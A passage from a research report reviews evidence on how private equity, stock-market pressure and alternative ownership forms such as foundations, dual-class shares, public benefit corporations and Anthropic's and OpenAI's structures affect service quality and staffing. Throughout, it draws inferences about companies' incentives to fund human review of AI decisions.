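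Kannan, Bruch, Song and two other researchers then studied staffing, as Miller describes in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*. Their study covers more than seven million emergency visits to 49 acquired hospitals and 293 matched ones from 2009 to 2019. Emergency department deaths at the acquired hospitals rose by seven per 10,000 visits relative to the matched hospitals, from a base of 52. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that salary spending fell by 18.2% in emergency departments, 15.9% in intensive care and 16.6% across the whole hospital, while the total number of employees fell by 11.6%. Hospital-wide salary spending per employee must therefore have fallen by about 6%, through lower pay, cheaper kinds of staff or both.

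Intensive care had a similar salary cut but no significant change in mortality, which makes it harder to claim that cutting staff directly causes deaths. *Study: Less staff, greater mortality in private equity hospital emergency departments* (Medical Economics, 2025) quotes the researchers' suggestion that intensive-care cuts may close beds and leave critically ill patients waiting in the emergency department. If so, some patients may have died there who would otherwise have died elsewhere in the hospital, and the seven extra deaths would overstate the rise for the hospital as a whole. More patients also left for other hospitals, and intensive-care stays became shorter. Song, the senior author, considers staffing cuts the likely explanation for the emergency deaths, but the study shows only that staffing and deaths both changed after private equity firms bought the hospitals.

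The two hospital studies share several authors, use Medicare data from the same years and cover almost the same number of purchases, so they are better read as two analyses of one group of deals than as a finding and an independent replication.

### Where patients did no worse, or better

*Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger sample, comparing 257 hospitals acquired by private equity firms with about 3,300 others between 2001 and 2018. The 30-day death rate for heart attack patients fell by 1.4 percentage points more at the acquired hospitals, and the result held after a correction for testing many outcomes. The study found no significant change in deaths among patients with stroke, heart failure, pneumonia or chronic lung disease.

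More than half of the acquired hospitals in that sample belonged to one company, Hospital Corporation of America (HCA), which private equity firms bought in 2006. Kannan and colleagues left HCA out because the purchase came before their data began. At the other hospitals, Cerullo and colleagues estimate that 30-day heart-attack deaths dropped by 1.1 percentage points, close to the 1.4-point drop at HCA. But the confidence interval runs from a drop of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5, so it is unclear whether the improvement was general or mostly at HCA. Heart-attack patients are also a small share of all patients, so their survival could improve while falls and infections increased on ordinary wards.

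A German study also finds fewer deaths from heart attacks after hospital acquisitions, but it shouldn't count as evidence about private equity because it doesn't separate out private equity buyers. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Eren Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) covers every verified change of ownership between 2012 and 2016. Heart-attack deaths fell by 1.24 percentage points across 125 acquired hospitals, which also became more likely to have a cardiac catheterisation laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries. Stroke deaths didn't change significantly. Nurse staffing for stroke patients rose in the year of purchase and then dropped below its earlier level. The study shows that a new owner with capital can save lives where equipment matters most. Stroke care depends more on coordination between people, and in that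 respect it is more like human review of AI.

Results for heart failure in the United States are less favourable. *Heart Failure Care and Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition of U.S. Hospitals* (Johnson, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 41 acquired hospitals with 192 others and found no significant change in 30-day deaths. But the acquired hospitals were admitting lower-risk patients after acquisition, so their death rate should have fallen if care had stayed the same.

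In *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, Jiao (2025) studied a younger group of patients, using over a million Medicaid-funded births at 66 acquired hospitals and 290 matched ones. She found no significant change in severe complications, length of stay, number of procedures or caesareans among low-risk mothers. But the acquired hospitals' share of local Medicaid births fell by 12%, with a larger estimated fall in states where Medicaid pays least relative to private insurers. These owners seem to have earned more by changing their mix of patients than by giving Medicaid mothers worse care. However, the acquired hospitals' quality figures don't include mothers who went elsewhere.

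The most recent American evidence comes from primary care. In *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026) followed 24,397 Medicare patients whose doctors worked in practices that private equity firms bought, along with 121,939 similar patients, from 2016 to 2022. Emergency visits fell by 1.4%. Hospital admissions that good primary care might have prevented changed by 0.2%, with an interval from −4% to +5%, so a large deterioration is unlikely. The study covers only 18 months after each purchase, which may be too short to show the effects of neglected diabetes or heart disease. It also follows patients and doctors over time, and doctors who stay after a sale may work much as before.

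*An Update on Impacts of Private Equity Ownership in Health Care* (Karamardian, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies, including 32 from an earlier review by Borsa and colleagues. Findings on patients' health were mostly negative, and ten studies reported significant cuts in staffing. No study found that patients' experience improved. The review counted findings without combining them into an average effect, so a small study counts as much as a large one. Several studies cover the same purchases, and seven of the 47 were conference presentations. The review supports the view that findings of harm are common in this literature, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the typical harm.

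### Could something else explain the harm?

Private equity funds choose what they buy, so later harm would prove little if the facilities were already getting worse. Funds tended to buy nursing homes with lower ratings, but Gupta and colleagues compare each home with its own past and found no sign that acquired homes were deteriorating faster than others before the purchase. Earlier research by Song and colleagues, which Miller describes, found that private equity firms more often bought financially healthier hospitals. Medical Economics reports that the 49 hospitals in the staffing study were in no greater financial distress before the purchase and that their clinical performance was no worse. Funds might still have picked hospitals for reasons that don't appear in any data set, and Kannan and colleagues say that their findings "do not imply causation".

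Changes in the mix of patients probably don't explain the harm either. In the studies of nursing homes, adverse events and heart failure, the acquired facilities seem to have ended up with lower-risk patients, which would make any harm look smaller. The staffing study found no clear change in the observable characteristics of emergency patients, according to Fierce Healthcare. Unrecorded differences between patients could still explain favorable results such as the fall in heart-attack deaths.

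For-profit ownership in general could also explain these findings. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) notes that earlier research found lower quality in for-profit nursing homes and in chains than in non-profit homes. Gupta and colleagues therefore compare private equity homes only with other for-profit homes. To test for the effect of chains, they looked separately at the five largest deals, in which funds bought chains that already had more than 100 homes and stayed about the same size. They still found a rise in deaths, so neither profit status nor chain management accounts for the result in nursing homes. The hospital studies are weaker on this point. They match acquired hospitals with others of the same ownership type, but the staffing study doesn't compare private equity purchases with other takeovers, so disruption from any change of owner could explain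 part of what it found.

The age of the data is a harder problem. The deals in the nursing-home study date from 2004 to 2015, and none of the hospital studies has data from after 2020. Dixit and colleagues, whose data reach 2022, were among those who found no meaningful harm. But they studied a different kind of care, so the comparison doesn't show that private equity owners have become more careful.

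### Debt, time horizon and hidden quality

The nursing-home study also tests why private equity ownership might be harmful. After a purchase, a home's interest payments rose by about 224% and its rent by about 77%, since funds often sell the buildings and the home then has to rent them back. The private equity firm Carlyle bought the HCR ManorCare chain for about $6.3 billion in 2007, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed, and sold the real estate four years later for $6.1 billion. The chain couldn't keep up with its rent and interest payments and entered bankruptcy in 2018.

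Staffing and ratings fell further at homes that had larger debts and other liabilities before the purchase. This suggests that financial pressure matters, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the debt that the buyout added. The result also fits both Shavell's explanation, that indebted owners have less to lose from damages, and the simpler one, that a home short of cash can't pay its staff.

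The evidence that short time horizons cause the cuts is weaker. If they do, a fund that buys late in its life should cut more, because it has less time before it must return money to investors. Gupta and colleagues found slightly larger falls in staffing and ratings at homes bought by older funds, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They note that all private equity funds have fairly short horizons, so a comparison among funds may miss the effect. The timing of the falls doesn't support the explanation either, since ratings and front-line staffing fell straight after the purchase and stayed lower for years. Owners who cut mainly because a sale was near would have waited longer, though the worked example in the previous section shows that a sale five years away can be near enough to encourage cuts when harm surfaces slowly.

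The pattern fits somewhat better with the theory of Hart and colleagues, in which owners cut quality that customers can't judge or don't act on. Admissions to the acquired nursing homes rose by 3.3% after the purchases, while their official ratings fell. The decline came entirely from homes that earned an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, where the government pays most of the bill and the patient has little reason to compare value. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity owners increased nurse availability in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones. By contrast, Jiao describes a study by La Forgia and Bodner in which success rates at fertility clinics rose after investors bought them. Most fertility patients pay for their own treatment and soon find out whether it worked.

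Two findings fit less well with the idea that quality falls where it is hidden. The nursing-home ratings were public, but families mostly didn't respond to them, and publishing how often reviewers overrule an AI system might make equally little difference. Medicare counts hospital-acquired infections and cuts payments because of them, yet infections rose, perhaps because the penalty was too small, or infections too rare, to outweigh the savings on staff.

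Jensen's more hopeful theory, that active owners remove waste and notice problems sooner, fits the evidence from nursing homes poorly. Funds that specialised in health care cut staffing more than other funds, and their homes' ratings fell further, so expertise didn't protect patients. The theory fits the evidence from HCA and the fertility clinics better.

For the prior-authorization contractor, this means that who the customer is indicates the risk better than when the company was sold. The patient doesn't choose the contractor and can't see how long a nurse spent on the file, so the contractor is much more like a nursing home than a fertility clinic.

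## Natural experiments on buyouts in other services and industries

Outside health care, researchers have found that quality sometimes improves after a buyout and sometimes gets worse. Restaurants broke fewer food-safety rules and factory and shop workers had fewer injuries, but students at for-profit colleges did worse and newspapers covered local government less. The buyers were all private equity funds with strong profit incentives and a plan to sell, so those features alone can't explain why the results differed.

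### Restaurant kitchens

Florida inspects every restaurant in the state, usually twice a year and mostly without warning. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2014) used the surprise inspections from 2002 to 2012 to follow about 3,700 Florida restaurants in 94 chains that private equity firms bought. After a purchase, critical violations, such as keeping food at an unsafe temperature, fell by about 0.66 per inspection relative to other restaurants, or roughly 15%. Less serious violations, such as poor lighting, didn't change. Violations had been flat in the three years before the purchase, and the decline built up over several years. Bernstein (2016), summarising the published version, reports that total violations fell by 25% after four years.

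The funds might have picked chains that were about to improve. To check this, Bernstein and Sheen compared restaurants owned by the chain with franchised ones, which independent businesses run under the same brand and menu. A chain's new owner can change the kitchens it owns but has little power over a franchisee's. In chains with both kinds, critical violations fell by about 0.54 per inspection in company-owned restaurants and by 0.22 in franchised ones, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. A chain that was improving anyway should have improved in both. Franchised restaurants with a company-owned one in the same zip code caught up later, perhaps because they had to compete with it.

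The restaurants became safer while employees per restaurant fell by 2.8%. Menu prices fell by about 4.4%, though that estimate is less certain. Much of the improvement was in food handling and training, which suggests that the new owners supervised people better. Violations fell more when the fund's partners had run businesses, particularly restaurants, than when they came from banking. A company that deploys AI could likewise catch more errors with fewer reviewers if it trained them well. But expertise doesn't always help customers, as the nursing homes showed.

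### Workplace injuries

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied listed US companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They matched each factory, warehouse or shop with up to five others of similar size in the same industry and compared the four years before the purchase with the four years after. Before the purchase, the acquired sites had 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees. Relative to the matched sites, this rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00, or 11% to 15%. An average site, with 448 employees, therefore had 3.3 to 4.5 fewer injuries a year. The fall appeared in the second year after the purchase and lasted at least until the fourth.

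Employers report their own injuries, so the new managers might have recorded fewer injuries without preventing any. To check this, Cohn and colleagues looked at surprise inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. The chance that an inspector found a serious violation fell by 22% to 29%, depending on the comparison group, so at least part of the drop in reported injuries was probably real.

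Injuries cost the employer money through lost working time, insurance premiums and fines. Companies whose injury rates fell most were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell. Injuries fell less after buyouts with more borrowing, which suggests that debt limited the improvement, although this estimate uses only the minority of deals for which the debt is known.

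The study also offers some evidence against the idea that private equity owners are more short-term than public shareholders. Injuries fell most at companies that had shown possible signs of short-termism while listed, such as unusually flattering accounts, close attention from stock analysts and shareholders who traded often. Injuries did not fall at companies that were already private, though that sample was small. A former executive of the buyout firm Welsh, Carson, Anderson and Stowe told the researchers that some plans allowed earnings to fall for two years while the company invested, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Cohn and colleagues call any conclusion about time horizons speculative.

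### For-profit colleges

*When Investor Incentives and Consumer Interests Diverge* (Eaton, Howell and colleagues, 2020) reports much worse results from 88 private equity deals involving 994 schools. After the buyouts, tuition and debt per student rose, while the schools put fewer resources into education. Graduation rates, loan repayment rates and graduates' earnings fell. When the government raised the limit on student loans, private equity-owned schools captured more of the extra aid than other schools did.

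A student usually buys one degree and learns what it is worth on the job market only years later. By then the college has received the tuition, much of it from government aid, and the fund may have sold the college. A graduate's low earnings therefore cost the owner little unless they deter new students.

### Newspapers

Newspaper reporters check what local officials say and do, and editors check what the reporters write. *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership* (Ewens, Gupta and Howell, 2022) followed 1,610 American daily newspapers, 262 of which private equity firms owned at some point between 2001 and 2019. After a purchase, the number of editors fell by 8.9% and the number of reporters by 7.3% relative to other papers, though the result for reporters is less certain. The number of interns and freelancers, who cost less, didn't change.

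The share of articles about local government fell by 3.6 percentage points, about a tenth of its average. The share about national politics rose, probably because a chain can print the same article in many papers. Turnout in county council elections, measured as a share of the whole population, fell by 0.82 percentage points from an average of 9%.

The papers lost editors, but the total number of articles also fell by 16.7%, so they may have had slightly more editors per article than before. This comparison is rough because the staff and article figures cover different sets of papers, but the figures don't show that each article got less checking. Coverage clearly shrank, with 23% fewer articles about local government. If the prior-authorization contractor from the earlier examples made a similar cut, the nurses might read each file as carefully as before but open fewer of them.

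The purchases also had benefits. Ewens and colleagues estimate that private equity ownership prevented about 11 closures, and digital circulation rose by 44% at the small group of papers with data. A town may be better off with a thinner newspaper than with none. Funds tended to buy papers with low circulation, which might have cut staff under any owner. But when the researchers reran the analysis as if each purchase had happened five years earlier, they found no similar loss of staff or local coverage. Papers that moved from private equity to family or independent ownership then published more about local government.

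*The New News Barons* (Peterson and Dunaway, 2023) found a larger effect at 211 major newspapers between 2005 and 2022. A purchase by an investment owner reduced the newsroom by about nine reporters and editors, or 14% of an average paper's staff. These investment owners include hedge funds, which generally have no deadline for selling. Ewens and colleagues' results were similar when they added the papers of Alden, the only hedge fund in their data. This is only weak evidence that the pressure for profit matters more than the planned sale, because neither study isolates the hedge funds' effect.

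### Can customers judge what they get?

The nursing-home results fitted the explanation that owners with strong profit incentives lower quality where customers can't judge it or somebody else pays. The other industries give it a broader test:

| Business | Can customers judge quality? | Who pays? | After the buyout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | They can judge the meal but can't see the kitchen | Diners | Fewer critical violations |
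| Factories, warehouses and shops | The harm falls on workers, who know some of the risks | The employer bears part of the cost | Fewer injuries |
| For-profit colleges | Only years later | Students and the government | Lower graduation rates and earnings |
| Local newspapers | Readers can't see stories that nobody wrote | Readers and advertisers | Less local government news |
| Nursing homes | Poorly | Often Medicare | More deaths |
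| Fertility clinics | Fairly soon | Mostly patients | Higher success rates |

Colleges, nursing homes and fertility clinics fit the explanation. But colleges and nursing homes combine quality that is hard to judge with a government that pays, so we can't tell from them which of the two causes the harm. Newspapers help a little in separating the two, because their quality fell without a large government subsidy. Articles about school boards and school districts, however, kept their share of the paper, and Ewens and colleagues suggest that parents care about this news and would notice if it went missing.

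Restaurants fit this pattern less easily, because the new owners improved most on practices diners can't see, such as storing chicken at the right temperature. But inspectors can see these practices, and they can fine or close a restaurant. Diners may also notice something, since chains with four more critical violations per inspection scored about a tenth of a star lower on Yelp. Restaurants with more violations were also more likely to close the following year. A chain's owner loses money when one dirty kitchen damages the brand, while a franchisee bears only part of that loss.

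Workplace injuries don't fit the explanation because they harm workers rather than customers. Two other cases contradict it more directly. Matsa, cited by Bernstein and Sheen, found that heavily indebted supermarkets appear to have let quality decline, even though shoppers pay for their own groceries and can judge a shop fairly well. Heart-attack deaths fell at the hospitals in the HCA buyout, even though a patient in an ambulance can hardly compare hospitals and an insurer usually pays.

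A broader explanation would be that quality suffers when the owner can keep the savings without paying for the harm. This fits the results on injuries, which employers pay for, and on restaurants, where owners risk penalties from inspectors and damage to the brand. It doesn't obviously explain the supermarket results, where a shortage of cash may have been the problem. An explanation is also easy to fit to a handful of cases after seeing the results, so this one needs testing on industries that nobody has studied yet.

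Another reason for caution is that researchers can study quality only where somebody records it, and the recording may itself protect quality. Florida's inspections supplied the data for the restaurant study and also gave owners a reason to keep their kitchens clean. The prior-authorization contractor faces no unannounced inspections of its refused requests.

### Who loses work after a buyout

Human review needs staff, so it matters whose jobs a new owner cuts. Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2019), in *The (Heterogenous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts*, compared thousands of US buyouts between 1980 and 2013 with millions of other firms. Over two years, employment relative to those firms fell by 12% when the target was listed but rose by 15% when it was already private. (The 13% figures quoted earlier come from a previous version of the paper.) The effects also differ persistently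 between private equity groups, and acquired companies add fewer jobs when their owner has rapidly increased its number of deals. Knowing which group is the buyer may therefore be more informative than knowing only that it is a private equity group.

More staff wouldn't guarantee more review per file. If the contractor hired 15% more nurses but handled 40% more files, nurses would spend about 18% less time on each file. Economists would probably record this as higher productivity, whether the software had improved or the nurses were hurrying.

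Service companies and office staff seem particularly exposed to job cuts after buyouts. *Private Equity and Employment*, an earlier study by several of the same economists, found that job losses came mainly from buyouts of listed companies and of firms in services and some other sectors. In the injury study, employment at acquired sites fell by 13%, with larger cuts at sites that had few injuries. Cohn and colleagues think the lost jobs were mostly administrative. An executive at one of the companies, Garden Ridge Pottery, told them that its administrative staff shrank from 350 to 60. People who review AI output usually work in offices too, so their jobs may be similarly exposed.

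Herkenhoff, Lerner and colleagues (2025), in *Private Equity and Workers*, found that funds also shrink their less productive plants relative to the more productive ones and move high-wage workers to the more productive ones. The evidence that funds move workers was stronger than the evidence that they hold down pay where workers have few other employers, or that they break unwritten promises to managers and top earners.

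*Buyouts with Payouts* (Isen, Richmond and colleagues, 2025) used US tax records to follow the people who worked at a company when a fund bought it. On average, their employment and earnings fell but recovered within a decade. Only older workers, higher-wage workers and managers had large, lasting losses. Many of them had owned part of the company and made very large gains from selling it, so some may have chosen to stop working. The effects on the vast majority of employees were small at most.

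*Private Equity and Pay Gaps Inside the Firm* (Fang, Goldman and Roulet, *Journal of Finance*, August 2026) used French records to compare 813 buyouts with 76,331 other firms between 1994 and 2017. The pay gap between managers and other staff narrowed by 4%, and the gap between older and younger staff by 21%. Managers left and joined more often, and the newcomers earned less, but the funds didn't cut the pay of people who stayed. Departing managers had earned 2.6% more than comparable colleagues, while new ones earned 7.1% less. If comparable managers earn €100,000, replacing a departing manager with a new one saves about €9,700 a year.

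A Dutch study of 56,000 employees, *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, found that people in poorer health lost far more income and work after buyouts than their healthier colleagues, though the buyouts didn't appear to worsen employees' health.

### What losing senior staff could mean for human review

None of these studies observed anyone reviewing AI output, so what follows is inference. Suppose the contractor's senior nurse has worked with its software for six years. She knows that it often refuses rehabilitation after a stroke when the hospital's notes are incomplete, and managers listen when she says so. A lower-paid replacement might have the same formal power to reverse a refusal but lack the experience to spot the pattern and the standing to complain about it. Review could then become a formality even if the number of reviewers stayed the same.

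The managers who set the nurses' workload also matter. A manager who built the review process may defend giving nurses six minutes per file, while one who arrived after the buyout with a stake in the sale price has less reason to. If the old manager was also an owner, their departure could weaken or strengthen review, since an owner who kept the savings might also have resisted paying for it.

Judging by the French results, this loss of experience would usually be modest. Managers at acquired firms left only about 8% more often than those at other firms, and the mix of occupations barely changed, so the funds were mostly filling the same posts with different people. Long service also halved an employee's risk of leaving. Fang and colleagues suspect that many of the departing managers had been paid more than their work was worth, in which case their departure might do little harm to review.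 The danger is probably greater when a fund merges a newly bought company into one it already owns. Isen and colleagues found larger job losses among managers in such deals. One senior nurse might then have to supervise reviewers at both companies.

Moving staff to more productive sites could help if the best nurses ended up with the hardest cases. But a fund that measured productivity only by completed files would move nurses to the office with the shortest checks.

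## Research on listed companies, shareholder horizons and control

The buyout studies don't settle whether stock-market investors are more patient than private equity funds. Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell most after buyouts of companies that had shown signs of short-termism while listed, so the stock market may push managers to skimp on safety. Every quarter, shareholders compare a listed company's earnings per share with analysts' forecasts, and managers who expect to fall short have a reason to cut spending.

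### What executives would give up to reach a target

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Most of those surveyed thought outsiders cared more about earnings than about any other number, and 78% said they would sacrifice long-term value to make earnings smoother. About half would accept only a small sacrifice, roughly a quarter a moderate one and 2% a large one. To reach an earnings target, 80% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value.

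The researchers had expected executives to prefer accounting adjustments to cuts in real spending, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. But the survey took place in late 2003, soon after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, when adjusting the accounts probably looked unusually dangerous.

Human review resembles maintenance in that the company books the cost at once, while the benefit is that something doesn't go wrong later. Suppose the prior-authorization contractor were listed, with 25 million shares, and were heading for quarterly earnings one cent per share, or $250,000 in total, below the forecast. Cutting the nurses' checks from six minutes to two saves $1 million a year, or $250,000 a quarter, which would close the gap, ignoring tax. The contractor could restore the six-minute checks the next quarter.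 Such pressure might therefore cause dips in review near the end of a quarter, which yearly averages would hide.

The survey shows what executives said they would do, which may differ from what they did. In a follow-up article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), Graham and colleagues say that the value companies destroy to hit earnings targets exceeds the losses in high-profile frauds of the time. The executives described their sacrifices only as small, moderate or large, so the comparison is at best a rough guess.

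### Investment by listed and private companies

Evidence from actual spending is mixed. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries, using about 300,000 yearly company records from 2001 to 2011. The listed companies invested roughly half as much relative to their assets and responded less when investment opportunities improved. Both gaps were wider in industries where share prices respond most strongly to earnings news, as one would expect if pressure from that news caused them.

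The private companies in this comparison were closely held, often by the people who ran them, so the result doesn't show that private equity funds are patient. The result does concern a large part of the economy, since 86.4% of American firms with more than 500 employees are private, according to Asker and Ljungqvist in *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*.

Feldman, Kawano and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from US corporate tax returns in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021). After they weighted the data to make listed and private companies comparable, listed companies invested more overall, especially in research and development. Companies also shifted investment towards research after listing and away from it after going private. The stock market may be good at financing risky projects that a bank wouldn't lend against, even if it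 also makes managers anxious about the next quarter.

The disagreement has limited bearing on human review, because both studies measure investment that appears in accounts or tax returns, while Stein's model predicts short-termism mainly in spending that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary costs. A company could invest heavily in new AI systems, which investors often welcome, while paying for fewer people to check them.

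### Injuries when earnings just meet the forecast

Safety spending is harder for investors to see. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched earnings data with the injury records of individual American workplaces from 2002 to 2011, giving 35,350 yearly records from 868 companies. A company that cut spending to reach an earnings forecast should match it or beat it slightly. Cuts would have been insufficient at a company that missed the forecast and unnecessary at one that beat it comfortably.

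About one worker in 24 was injured in a year when the company met or just beat its forecast, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to a summary by OHS Insider. After adjustment for other differences, injury rates were still 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat the forecast than in other periods.

The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. At the contractor, the equivalents would be more files per nurse and less training. The link was also stronger where unions had less presence and where injury claims affected the employer's insurance premiums less. Similarly, in the buyout research, quality suffered most when owners could save money without paying for the harm.

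This is an association, and a late rush of orders could both help a company narrowly meet its forecast and tire its workers. But such a rush should also have raised injuries at companies that comfortably beat their forecasts. Managers under pressure might also record fewer injuries, which would make the true gap larger. The sample excludes financial firms and regulated industries, which is a more serious limit for this report because banks and insurers are among the heaviest users of AI.

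Analysts may protect workers as well as endanger them. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries. These companies invested more in safety and were more likely to include safety clauses in the chief executive's contract, and their managers were more likely to discuss safety in earnings calls. The relationship was stronger where unions were weak, which suggests that analysts partly substituted for unions.

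The two findings are compatible, since analysts can make a company safer in most years and still set a target that tempts managers to cut corners in a year when they might miss it. The findings are harder to reconcile with Cohn and colleagues, who found that safety improved most after buyouts of companies that analysts had followed closely.

The harmful effect seems more likely than the helpful one to carry over to human review of AI. Analysts can ask about injuries partly because employers have to record them. Few companies publish how long their reviewers spend on a case or how often they overrule the software, so an analyst would have little to ask about, while the pressure to meet the earnings target would be just as strong.

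### Pay that rewards patience

If short horizons cause the cuts, changing managers' horizons should change their behaviour. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen tested this in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017). Chief executives usually receive shares that they can't sell for several years. Boards decide long in advance when the shares will become saleable, so the timing is unlikely to depend on how promising the company's investments look at that point. Research spending and capital investment grew more slowly when more of the chief executive's shares were about to become saleable. This is close to a direct test of Stein's prediction that managers who expect to sell soon will sacrifice more long-term value.

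In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, Flammer and Bansal (2017) studied the opposite change. Shareholders of American companies sometimes vote on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. A company where 51% voted in favour probably resembles one where 49% did, except that the proposal passed, so comparing companies just above and just below the threshold comes close to a randomised experiment. The share price rose by about 1% when a proposal narrowly passed. In later years these companies performed better and put more into innovation and relations with groups such as employees.

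The method estimates the effect at companies where shareholders were almost evenly divided, and the effect may differ where nearly all of them agreed. The measures of how companies treated people were also ratings, which may reflect policies and publicity as much as conduct. Still, given the two studies, it is hard to argue that shareholders' horizons have no effect on managers.

They also suggest a remedy that doesn't require a different owner. The contractor's board could hold back part of the chief executive's bonus until three years of appeals and lawsuits had come in. This would work only for errors that eventually surface.

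### The case that short-termism is overstated

Kaplan (2018), in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, argues that critics have warned about short-termism for around forty years, so if they were right, the damage should be visible by now. Companies that had neglected good long-term investments for that long should be earning poor profits, yet American corporate profits have been close to record highs. Venture capital and private equity funds, which can wait longer than a quarter, should have made extraordinary returns by funding the neglected projects, but Kaplan finds little sign of this over the long run. Investors have also paid high prices relative to current earnings, which they wouldn't do if they ignored the distant future.

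This is good evidence against the claim that the stock market has badly damaged American business. It doesn't rule out smaller effects, and most of the surveyed executives admitted to a modest loss at their own companies. Profits could also have been even higher without short-termism, or have risen for unrelated reasons such as weaker competition.

A more important limitation is that Kaplan tests for losses to investors. Suppose the contractor's shorter checks save $1 million a year and cause $3 million of harm, all of it to patients. Profits rise in the first year and stay higher, so long-run profits, fund returns and share prices would show no damage. The sceptics could therefore be right about short-termism while companies still do too little human review, whatever their owners' horizons.

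### Founders with extra votes

Some companies try to limit the influence of impatient investors by issuing shares with different voting rights. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's ten carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, with a tenth of the equity. Outside shareholders can sell, which lowers the price, but they don't have enough votes to dismiss the founder.

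In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter and reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that extra votes cause good management, because the founders who can insist on keeping control are those of the most sought-after companies.

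Other research finds that control without much ownership costs shareholders money. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) studied American companies where insiders held a larger share of the votes than of the equity. The wider that gap was, the more chief executives were paid and the more often they made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Outside investors also put a lower value on the company's cash, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it.

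None of this shows how founder-controlled companies treat customers or people judged by an algorithm. Like any controlling owner, a founder can strengthen human review or weaken it, and outside shareholders can't stop either. Mark Zuckerberg has majority control of Meta, yet the company has moved to automate much of its internal risk review. A founder still gains from each dollar saved, so special shares lengthen the horizon without weakening the profit incentive.

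### Foundations and public benefit corporations

Foundation ownership changes the owner's profit incentive as well as its time horizon. In Denmark, charitable foundations control several of the largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose foundation holds about three-quarters of the votes and just over a quarter of the shares. Nobody can buy the foundation, and its board can't keep the dividends.

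Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that Danish companies owned by foundations changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Børsting and Thomsen (2017) found in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* that foundation-owned companies also had better reputations, paid employees more and kept them for longer. If the earlier arguments about unpayable damages and senior nurses are right, low debt and experienced staff should both make careful review more likely.

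These comparisons can't show that the foundation caused the difference. A founder is more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already stable and profitable, and Danish employers face strong unions and regulation. Companies with foundation owners also cut costs when business worsens. Novo Nordisk announced in September 2025 that it would cut about 9,000 jobs, more than a tenth of its workforce.

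A public benefit corporation, by contrast, can have ordinary investors who appoint the board. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. This duty protects directors from shareholder lawsuits over money spent on that purpose. It protects the people affected much less, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A patient whom the contractor wrongly refused would have no claim under this law.

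The duty to balance also leaves directors a lot of discretion. A board that considered six-minute checks and chose two-minute ones could say it had weighed the patients' interests. The legal form is recent, and there seems to be no good study of whether companies that adopt it harm fewer people than similar companies that don't.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Two large AI developers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, combine several of these devices. Both also use their own models in their work, so they are deployers too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its stock-market listing, describes its arrangements. OpenAI's *Our structure* and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the company and the state, describe OpenAI's arrangements.

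| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on the rest | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them and can replace them at any time |
| Financial stake of those who choose | None through the trust's special share; the founders also own ordinary shares | The Foundation held 26% of the company in October 2025 |
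| What directors must consider | Shareholders' financial interests, people affected and the public purpose | On safety and security, only the mission; otherwise also the interests of shareholders and others |

Anthropic's structure protects its leaders almost completely from public shareholders. According to Lichtenberg, the filing says ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Investors still bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $94 billion in all, in the offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). This fits Kaplan's view that the stock market will pay for distant profits.

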